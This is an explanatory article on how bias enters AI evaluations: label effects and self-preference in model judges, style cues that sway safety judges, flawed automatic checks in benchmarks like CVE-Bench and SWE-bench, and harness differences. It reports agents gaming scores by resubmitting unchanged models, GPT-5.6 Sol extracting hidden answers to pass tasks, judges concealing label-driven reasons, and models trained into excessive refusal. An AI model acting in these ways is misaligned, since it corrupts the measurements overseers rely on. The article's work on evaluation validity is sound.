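Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 points, two and a half times as much as people's. All 13 models favoured the passage labelled as human. The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, but Queneau's fame doesn't seem to explain the bias. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when the labels read only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and even when a label credited "an award-winning AI". In a second experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with versions by all 14, and the shift was 25.8 points.

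The judges' explanations changed along with their choices. Models chose GPT-4's version of the story in Cockney, a London dialect, in 9 of 39 runs with true labels and in 35 of 39 with swapped labels. They praised the translator's phonetic spelling when it was labeled as a person's work, but called it "nearly incomprehensible" or a caricature when it was labeled as a model's.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) counted how often six model judges mentioned a human or AI label when they explained their choices. The rate was typically zero and rarely above 2%, even for judges whose choices the labels had clearly influenced. The explanations instead gave plausible comments about style, so auditing a judge by reading its reasons would miss most of this bias.

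Other experiments found much smaller effects. Nahar and colleagues gave their comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no significant difference between any two labels. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement, from 0% to 100%, with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. The models rated every statement without a label and under nine labels, for 192,000 ratings in total. Attributing a statement to a language model changed each judge's average rating by less than one percentage point.

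Much of this disagreement probably arises because some judges chose between texts and others rated them. Suppose a judge would rate two texts 8.0 and 7.9, and a label adds 0.2 to the weaker one. The ratings hardly change, but a judge that has to pick a winner reverses its choice. If many pairs are that close, a small bias in the ratings can change many of the choices. Haverals and Martin's judges chose between passages of similar quality. Germani and Spitale's judges gave ratings, and most of their averages were above 90% without any label, which left little room for a label to raise them.

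*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) compared votes and ratings on the same texts. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote ten short blog posts. The same three models then judged all 30 posts with no author labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels. False labels changed the share of votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but changed quality ratings by at most 12.

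Posts generally did better when labelled "Claude" and worse when labelled "Gemini". Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes when it saw no labels, 11% when they carried its own name, and 51% when they carried Claude's. Saraf and colleagues also claim that judges consistently favoured posts they believed were their own, but Gemini's votes contradict this. With only ten titles and no significance tests, the exact percentages mean little, though a swing from 11% to 51% is hard to dismiss.

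Real names also make it hard to tell whether a judge is responding to a model's reputation or to being told that the answer is its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this by telling judges only that an item was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Ten models each repeatedly picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and the same models judged the resulting sets. Chae and colleagues matched sets that a judge had scored almost equally without labels, then showed the judge each set under both descriptions.

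Judges scored a set 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own. Which model had actually picked the set made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 did this by raising the scores of sets it took to be its own, and GPT-5.5 by lowering the scores of sets it took to be another model's. When the judges assessed research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. These effects matter most in systems where a model grades drafts that it knows it wrote.

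Nationality had the largest effects in Germani and Spitale's data. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered the average agreement of Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. The model's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that someone from China should support China's official position. It seems to have judged whether the opinion suited the author, which was not what the researchers had asked. A label can therefore change which question a judge answers as well as how generously it scores.

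### Self-preference without a label

A model judge may also favour text from its own model when it isn't told the source, a tendency called self-preference. In Saraf and colleagues' experiment without labels, each judge voted for its own posts 45% to 50% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge choosing among three equally good posts would do so a third of the time. Chae and colleagues describe two proposed explanations. The judge may recognise its own writing, or it may prefer text that it finds predictable, which its own text usually is.

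A model that writes good answers would often choose its own even if it judged fairly. Quality can't easily explain Gemini's votes, since the other two judges gave its unlabelled posts only 7% to 12% of their votes. But it could explain a lot of self-preference elsewhere, and researchers have found several ways to separate self-preference from quality.

One way to separate a model's bias toward its own answers from their actual quality is to use an outside standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the scores a model gives its own answers and subtracts trusted "gold" judgements of the same answers. If the model's scores average 8.2 and the gold judgements average 7.9, only the extra 0.3 counts as bias. This estimate is only as reliable as the gold judgements. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) instead compares answers of about equal quality, so a fair judge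 should not favour its own.

Questions with correct answers allow a stricter test. If a judge prefers its own wrong answer, the answer's quality can't justify the choice, but the judge may have missed the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how often the same judge picks a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. If a judge picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's wrong answers to the same questions 36% of the time, only the 4-point difference counts as self-preference. According to Chae and colleagues, this method attributes roughly 90% of the self-preference that earlier researchers measured to the judges' difficulty in telling good answers from bad.

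Chae and colleagues' own experiment also found little self-preference without labels. Seven of the ten judges scored their own sets higher on average. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. After adjusting for set quality and each judge's strictness, the average self-preference was 0.003 points (−0.05 to 0.06).

That estimate leaves out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Including them gives 0.18 (0.13 to 0.23). A further analysis of all ten judges, which allowed each its own degree of bias, found no significant average bias. But the biases varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points between judges, so an average near zero may again hide individual judges that favour or penalise themselves. The task also removed each model's wording, which would be the source of self-preference in ordinary text if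 judges recognise their own answers that way.

### Whether a checkable answer protects the judge

If the medical rule of thumb carries over, labels should matter less when an answer is simply right or wrong. Chae and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear whether label effects extend to tasks with verifiable answers. Two experiments come fairly close to a direct test, which would swap the same author labels on open-ended items and on items that a program can check, then compare how much the labels shift judgments of each.

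Marioriyad and colleagues had their six judges compare 100 pairs of stories and 100 pairs of explanations for laypeople, mostly of scientific or other factual matters, and swapped several kinds of label. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared four sets of questions about which response people had preferred with four sets of multiple-choice questions that had correct answers. They added false claims that most people, or an authority, supported the wrong answer, rather than using author labels, and measured the change in the average accuracy of five judges.

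| Cue | Open-ended or preference items | Factual items |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI author, GPT-4o | 16-point shift | 6-point shift |
| Human or AI author, Qwen3 | 25-point shift | 7-point shift |
| Written in 2025 or 1950, GPT-4o | 16-point shift | 30-point shift |
| False majority, five judges | 17 to 38 points lost | 0 to 4 points lost |
| False authority, five judges | From 1 point lost to 8 gained | 11 to 17 points lost |

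The results for author labels favour the rule, but they are imprecise. Even if no verdict flipped against the label, the 10-point difference for GPT-4o would have an interval from about 1 to 19. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two shifts were almost the same (7 and 6 points). The explanations are also not strictly checkable, because judges had to decide which one was clearer and more informative as well as more accurate.

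For dates, the pattern reversed in five of the six judges. An earlier paper by the same group, *The Silent Judge* (2025), reports the same contrast between authors and dates, but its recency figures for GPT-4o are identical to the later paper's, so it is probably not independent confirmation. The reversal makes some sense, because an explanation of science from 1950 may well be out of date, while a story from 1950 is not worse for its age. Similarly, an expert's support is better evidence about chemistry than about which of two replies people will like. Judges seem to give a cue more weight where it would normally be informative, so they are less swayed by some cues and more swayed by others on factual questions.

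Wang and colleagues' data also suggest that false authority sways a judge less when the judge can work out the answer. When an authority supported the wrong answer to a maths question, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell only from 94% to 91%, while that of the related but weaker DeepSeek-V3 fell from 60% to 33%. Results for individual judges are noisy, however. Another judge scored 37% on maths without any cue in one experiment and 57% in the other, though nothing relevant should have changed. The average losses to false authority are more convincing, since they appeared in all four subjects.

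One exercise in Haverals and Martin's experiment shows that labels can sway a judge even when the task has a rule anyone could check, if the judge doesn't check it. The exercise was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Queneau's translator never used the letter, but GPT-4 used it nine times. Swapping the labels still raised the share of models choosing GPT-4's version from 29% to 64%, about the same as the average shift across all styles. One model praised the text for leaving out the letter. Among people, the share fell from 39% to 18% when GPT-4's version carried the human label, so the label did not lead them to excuse its use of "e". Only 64 people took part in this comparison, and chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time.

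The label influenced people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, even though experts had established which comments contained fallacies. An "e" is easy to see, but a bad argument takes some effort to find, and people who trusted the author may not have made that effort. This would explain why having a right answer sometimes protects raters from the label's influence and sometimes doesn't. The label has less influence on raters who have checked the answer than on raters who could have checked it but didn't.

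The missing experiment could use pairs of computer programs. Each pair would be judged twice, with the author labels swapped the second time. In half of the pairs, only one program would pass a set of tests, and judges would pick the one they thought was correct. In the other half, both would pass, and judges would pick the more readable one. Suppose swapping the labels shifted verdicts toward the favoured label by 16 percentage points on readability and 6 on correctness. Detecting that difference would take about 150 pairs of each kind if verdicts flipped only in the label's favour, and nearly 500 if another fifth of them flipped at random. Some judges should also run the tests while others only read the code, to show whether labels matter less because the question has a testable answer or because the judge has tested it.

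## Model judges that decide whether an answer is harmful

Researchers can run tests to find out whether a program works, but no such test shows whether an answer to a dangerous request is harmful. People could judge the answers, but a single comparison may involve thousands of them, so safety researchers mostly use model judges. A judge typically sees only the request and the answer, and isn't told which model wrote it. This resembles blinding, but the answer's style may still reveal which arm it came from.

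### How researchers produce a safety score

Suppose a team has trained a model to refuse harmful requests and wants to compare it with the original. The team chooses a set of test requests, such as the 400 in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark covering subjects from cybercrime to copyright. It collects both models' answers, writes a rubric that defines a harmful answer, and has the judge apply the rubric to every answer. Each model's score is the share of its answers judged harmful. If the team has altered the requests to get past the models' safety training, this share is usually called the attack success rate.

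Somebody has to use judgement at every step.

| Step | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|
| Choosing the requests | Whether a helpful answer would really be harmful |
| Collecting the answers | How many answers to collect for each request, and how many must be harmful for the request to count |
| Writing the rubric | Where acceptable help ends, for example when an answer gives partial help with warnings |
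| Giving the verdict | Whether this particular answer meets the definition |
| Comparing the rates | Which benchmarks and which versions of the method to report |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much the choice of test requests can matter. One published set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. The set also had ten requests about political activities, and the researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them.

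Chouldechova and colleagues also found a paper that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but counted success differently for each. The first attack succeeded if any of 392 answers to a request was harmful, whereas the second had one answer per request. A model with a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time will give at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

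Choices like these make it hard to compare scores from different papers. They are less of a problem within one comparison, because a careful team uses the same requests, rubric and counting method for both models. But detection bias can still arise, because the judge gives a separate verdict on each answer and can be more lenient with one model's answers than with the other's.

### How reliable the judges are

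*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available safety judges on 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them harmful. The best judge missed 2% of the harmful answers and the worst missed 50%. The judges also flagged between 10% and 22% of the harmless answers. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on which judge a team chooses.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also change how many answers are judged harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same set of answers, which six models had given to HarmBench's requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. Most of the variation came from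 rewordings that were supposed to be equivalent. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was most accurate.

A judge can be stricter with every model without changing how the models compare, but the rewordings affected some models more than others. With one version, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 both scored 3.9%. With another, Kimi scored 12.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 5.2%, so the odds ratio between them rose from 1 to 2.5 although their answers had not changed. This isn't necessarily an error, because Kimi may give more borderline answers that only a strict judge counts as harmful.

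Across the 12 versions, the share of answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points for copyright requests but only 3.5 points for cybercrime, though the average shares were similar (17.5% and 15.0%). Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer that paraphrases a copyrighted text is harmful. The larger variation for copyright fits the medical rule of thumb, but it comes from one judge and one benchmark. It also shows only that the verdicts are unstable, not that they favour a particular arm.

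Changing the definition of harm may have less effect than researchers intend. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety, or a context, that conflicted with their existing tendencies. Together with Zhang's results, this suggests that a rubric gives researchers only partial control over the verdicts, because small changes in wording can have a large effect while a real change of standard may have very little.

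*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It compared four judges with human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and they considered 1,437 of those 6,642 answers (22%) harmful. For the main test, the researchers then selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. This procedure leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the result applies to doubtful answers and not to a whole benchmark.

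How judges label doubtful answers can change how attacks rank. When the researchers corrected one set of attack success rates for false alarms, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. Using several judges may not solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### How style can reveal the arm

Safety training often teaches a model to apologise, refuse, add warnings and offer other help. If only one arm has had this training, an apology strongly suggests which arm an answer came from. A judge can be biased even without detecting that there are two arms. If it has learned that apologies usually accompany safe answers, it may score apologetic answers too leniently, and most of those will come from the treated arm.

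In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges, all models from 2023 and 2024, using 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related requests. Three people had also compared the answers in each pair. In one test, the judge had to say which of two copies of an answer was safer. The copies were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the copy with the apology won more often than it lost, by 97 percentage points.

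That figure exaggerates the problem for ordinary comparisons, because a judge choosing between two nearly identical texts has little else to base its choice on. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had the judges compare answers from two different models and added apologies to one model's answers, which raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points. But Command R Plus hardly reacted to apologies in either test, and the smaller Command R marked them down. Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably harder to sway, so a high rate of agreement would not have shown which judges were safe to use.

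Eiras and colleagues tested style more broadly by having a language model rewrite their 100 answers as bullet points, news reports and stories. People almost always gave the new versions the same labels as the originals. The model judges changed their labels more often, especially for the stories.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, as stories | Harmless answers flagged, original | Harmless answers flagged, as stories |
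|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With only 50 harmful answers, WildGuard's increase from one missed answer to six could be due to chance. HarmBench's judge went from missing six to missing 18, which is much harder to attribute to chance. With that judge, a training method that only made a model write in a more literary style would appear to make it safer.

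Judges can also label a safe answer harmful because of its style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Researchers can't blind the judge by deleting every apology and refusal, because the training is meant to produce refusals, and a judge is right to score a plain refusal as safe. Answers that apologise and then help anyway are harder to judge. A team could have another model rewrite both arms' answers in the same neutral style before the judge sees them, though the rewriting might add or remove harmful details.

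The team could then test the blinding by asking another model to guess which arm each answer came from. The guesses may be good simply because the training works and most refusals come from the treated arm, just as patients may guess their treatment correctly because it worked. Testing only answers that people have labelled harmful would be more informative. If the guesses are still better than chance, something other than whether the answer is harmful is revealing the arm.

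### Equal and unequal error

Errors by the judge don't necessarily bias a comparison. Suppose each arm has 200 answers, of which 60 are truly harmful, so the new training has no effect. The table shows what happens if the judge misses some harmful answers but never flags a harmless one.

| What the judge misses | Counted as harmful, treated arm | Counted as harmful, control arm | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
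| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 35% in both arms | 39 | 39 | 1 |
| 35% in the treated arm, 18% in the control arm | 39 | 49 | 0.75 |

In the last row, training that has no real effect appears to cut the odds of a harmful answer by a quarter. The 35% and 18% error rates come from the unblinded medical assessors in the first within-trial review, who overlooked more failures among treated patients. Applying these rates to safety judges is an assumption, since nobody has shown that the judges make errors this often.

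The judge's overall accuracy does not reveal the bias. With equal error, the judge misclassifies 42 of the 400 answers, so its accuracy is 89.5%. With unequal error, it misclassifies only 32, so its accuracy is 92%, and a team that chose the more accurate judge would get the false result.

Collecting more answers can make the false effect statistically significant. With 200 answers per arm, the 95% interval for the odds ratio of 0.75 runs from 0.46 to 1.20, so a careful team would not claim an effect. With 2,000 answers per arm and the same error rates, the interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.87, which excludes 1.

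A judge that errs at the same rate in both arms can still make a real effect look smaller. If the training halves the number of harmful answers from 60 to 30, a judge that misses 35% of them in both arms will count 39 and about 20. The gap between the arms shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 10. False alarms shrink the measured effect further, because they add harmless answers to both counts.

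Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that covers both kinds of error:

expected score = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The hit rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers it flags. In their example, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it flags 46% of the first system's answers and 60% of the second's. Together, these figures imply hit rates of 76% and 90%, and false-alarm rates of 16% and 30%. The odds ratio for a flagged answer, comparing the first system with the second, is 0.57 even though the two systems are equally safe.

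Errors that differ between arms also occur in practice. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that its main judge agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers. But the judge rated 32.3% of the answers in one control condition as harmful, and the human raters' figure was far lower. This error made the effect under study look smaller.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system. A team that knows the hit rate and false-alarm rate in each arm can use the formula to calculate the true rates. In the worked example, dividing 39 by 0.65 and 49 by 0.82 gives about 60 harmful answers in both arms, which removes the false effect.

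Measuring these rates takes a lot of human labels. A team would need about 100 truly harmful answers from each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 35% and 18%. If 30% of answers are harmful, people would have to label more than 300 per arm, compared with the 200 in the example. A typical check on a hundred or so answers can show that a judge is broadly competent, but it is too small to show that the judge's error rates are the same in both arms.

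### Who scored a recent comparison of safety methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do safety research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues compared each trained model with its untrained version. The best methods reduced all ten failures on benchmarks that the agents had never seen.

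For these results, some benchmarks scored answers with fixed rules, such as checking for a match with the correct answer, and others used a model judge. No human scored individual answers. Chen and colleagues also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model converses with the model under test and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and judged them. For harmful requests, a clear refusal scores 1, and concrete, usable help scores 8 or more.

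The paper's description of the audits doesn't mention whether the trained model was labeled for the judge or whether any step was taken to hide which model was which. Even without a label, the judge might have been able to identify the trained model, because it had the whole conversation, including any apologies and warnings. Self-preference is less of a concern, since none of the small models was a version of Claude.

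The auditor is a second possible source of bias. It generates a new scenario for each conversation, so the two arms don't get identical questions. If the trained model's style led the auditor to press less hard, the trained model would have fewer chances to misbehave. This would be performance bias, which blinding the judge would not remove.

Chen and colleagues did address the problem that a model can score well by refusing more. In one experiment, each group of agents worked on a single benchmark of harmful requests. On HarmBench, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 28.6% for the methods that passed. At least one of the rejected methods produced a model that answered only about 6% of harmless requests.

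The same thing happened in a larger experiment, where agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 on a combined scale where 100 would be perfect. Another method scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too much. The judge may have made no mistake, since a model that refuses everything does give no harmful answers. Neither blinding nor a more accurate judge would therefore fix the score. That requires a separate measure of helpfulness, which in this experiment came from the judge's ratings of the same audit conversations.

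Selection can also turn random error into bias. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, and Chen and colleagues point out that the best of so many noisy scores will be too high, while the untrained model's score is not inflated in this way. Some agents exploited this deliberately. Of 39 methods that the researchers identified as cheating, 26 involved resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers did not use the Petri audits to choose methods in the main experiments, so selection did not bias the audit results.

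Before using a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its test examples and 25 answers by hand. That sample is large enough to catch a badly broken scorer, but far too small to show whether a judge misses more harmful answers in one arm than in the other.

A judge's bias toward a model's style matters less when the measured effect is large. In audits of prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, training lowered the average score from 8.7 to 2.1. The style effects that other researchers have measured are unlikely to explain a drop that large. For deception, the score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, with a margin of error of 0.6. Chance doesn't explain that drop, but part of it could come from the judge being somewhat more lenient with the trained model's style.

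## Exploit success and other outcomes checked by a program

When researchers test whether a model can break into a computer system, a program can check whether the break-in worked. Scoring such outcomes requires no judgement, but people still decide what the program checks and how much help each model gets.

### How a program confirms that an exploit worked

An exploit uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its owner doesn't want. In a "capture the flag" test, the designers hide a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. The model submits what it finds, and a program compares this with the true flag. If the flaw makes software crash, a program can run the model's input on a fresh copy of the software and record whether it crashes. A program can also check the target system after the attack, for example to see whether a website has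 stopped responding.

When a program checks an answer by comparing two strings, a researcher who hopes the new model will do well can't alter the result at that step. The program applies the same test whichever model submitted the answer. An apology can sway a model judge, but it doesn't affect a string comparison.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude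 Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (version) of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 3 of 10.

These counts are hard to dispute, but ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least as large as three successes against six would occur by chance about 37% of the time. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

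### When the check is wrong

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions that a trustworthy check must meet. Outcome validity means the program records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. They applied a checklist based on these conditions to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity.

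One of the ten, τ-bench, tests agents that handle customers' requests. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and an agent passes them by leaving the booking alone. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Checks can also be too harsh. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks broke because websites had changed since the designers wrote the checks. This lowered one leading agent's score in the browser section by 28 percentage points.

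Even a correct record can mislead when a task requires more than one ability. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the Cooling Tower range and didn't finish it. AISI therefore warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Zhu and colleagues also used their checklist to correct CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. For one kind of attack, the program checked for signs of an attempt instead of evidence that the attack had worked, which inflated agents' measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. A second check counted any contact with a forbidden outside server as proof that the agent had made the application send the request, although agents could reach that server directly. Fixing this check lowered success rates by 10 percentage points.

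Zhu and colleagues say the correction removed an overestimate of 33 points. That figure probably applies to one kind of attack, not to the whole benchmark. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on cyber agents that collects published CVE-Bench results, gives 12.5% as the best overall success rate in the original study, and a rate of 12.5% can't be 33 points too high.

Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench included the fixes, and version 2.1 tightened one success criterion. *CyberEvolver* notes that OpenAI's February 2026 documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex still used version 1.0. The model scored 90% on 34 of the 40 tasks. Nobody can tell from that score how much of it came from the faulty checks, and comparing it with a later model's score on version 2.1 would be a mistake.

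A program applies the same rule to every model, but its errors cancel out in a comparison of two models only if both trigger them equally often. The same condition applies to the judges of harmful answers. An audit by OpenAI shows how two models may trigger a program's errors at different rates.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit, which examined a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and a program runs tests on the fix. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

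| Flaw | Problems (of 138) | How a correct solution fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 49 (35.5%) | The tests demand a detail, such as the name of a function, that the description never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 26 (18.8%) | The tests also check for features that the description doesn't ask for |
| Other | 7 (5.1%) | Various |

The 59.4% figure applies only to these hard problems, but the 82 flawed problems are still 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure real progress.

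Some tests are flawed because they require a detail that the problem description leaves out. A model can still pass such a test if it saw the original solution in its training data and remembers the detail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included such a detail from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the original solutions.

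Suppose that two equally skilled models each solve all 418 problems that the audit did not find flawed. One of them also remembers the details needed to solve 31 of the flawed ones, so it scores 89.8% and the other scores 83.6%. The 6.2-point gap is slightly larger than the rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The program's scores would be as biased towards one model as a biased rater's, even though nobody wanted that result.

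OpenAI's audit was also one-sided. It examined only problems that OpenAI's own model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lenient. The imaging company in the sotorasib trial similarly re-read scans from the docetaxel arm alone. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found some of the benchmark's tests too lenient, with wrong solutions passing for 5.2% of its problems.

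After the audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew the recommendation because its own review found that roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In its account of this second review, OpenAI explains that programmers write tests to confirm one particular change to their own project, not to recognise every correct solution a stranger might produce.

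Building the check therefore requires judgement. *CWE-bench* (2026), which asks agents to find and repair security flaws, used panels of human reviewers and model judges to improve each automatic check so that it would reject incomplete or memorised repairs. Judgement at this stage has an advantage over judgement during scoring, because designers who settle the check before seeing any model's solution can't tailor it to a particular model. They lose that protection if they revise the check after seeing which models failed.

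### Deciding what counts as cheating

People can also apply judgement after a program has scored a result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often passed tasks by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of agent software.

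| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

How researchers score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four without cheating, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the researchers drop those runs. These tasks are therefore longer than the model's time horizon in the first case and shorter in the other two.

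Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be unfair if it found a quicker way. Dropping the runs in which it cheated assumes that those tasks were like the rest, but this left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

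METR's standard method settles in advance how to count cheating. But someone or something has to detect the cheating first, and METR doesn't mention hiding the model's identity at that stage. A reviewer who expects a certain model to cheat may search its runs more thoroughly and so find more cheating, just as doctors find more symptomless tumours when a drug's side effects lead to more scans. A model that hides its cheating well would cause the opposite error, because the passes it got by cheating would stay in its score. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat.

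Cheating is even harder to define when the task is hacking. If an agent reaches the flag by a route that the designers didn't foresee, it may have exploited a mistake in the test that no real target would contain, or it may have shown the skill that the test was meant to measure. The flag matches either way, so people have to decide which it was, and by then they usually know which model they are judging.

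### Unequal effort

Unequal care can change how many patients die in a trial. Similarly, if researchers give one AI model more time, better tools or more attempts than another, the comparison is unfair even though the program records the results correctly.

Much of the effort goes into the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and limits. On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

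In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, so comparing the harnesses at the same setting is fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
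|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The Provider Adapter also made the runs 34% to 60% cheaper, depending on the setting. Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. It now reports both scores, clearly labeled.

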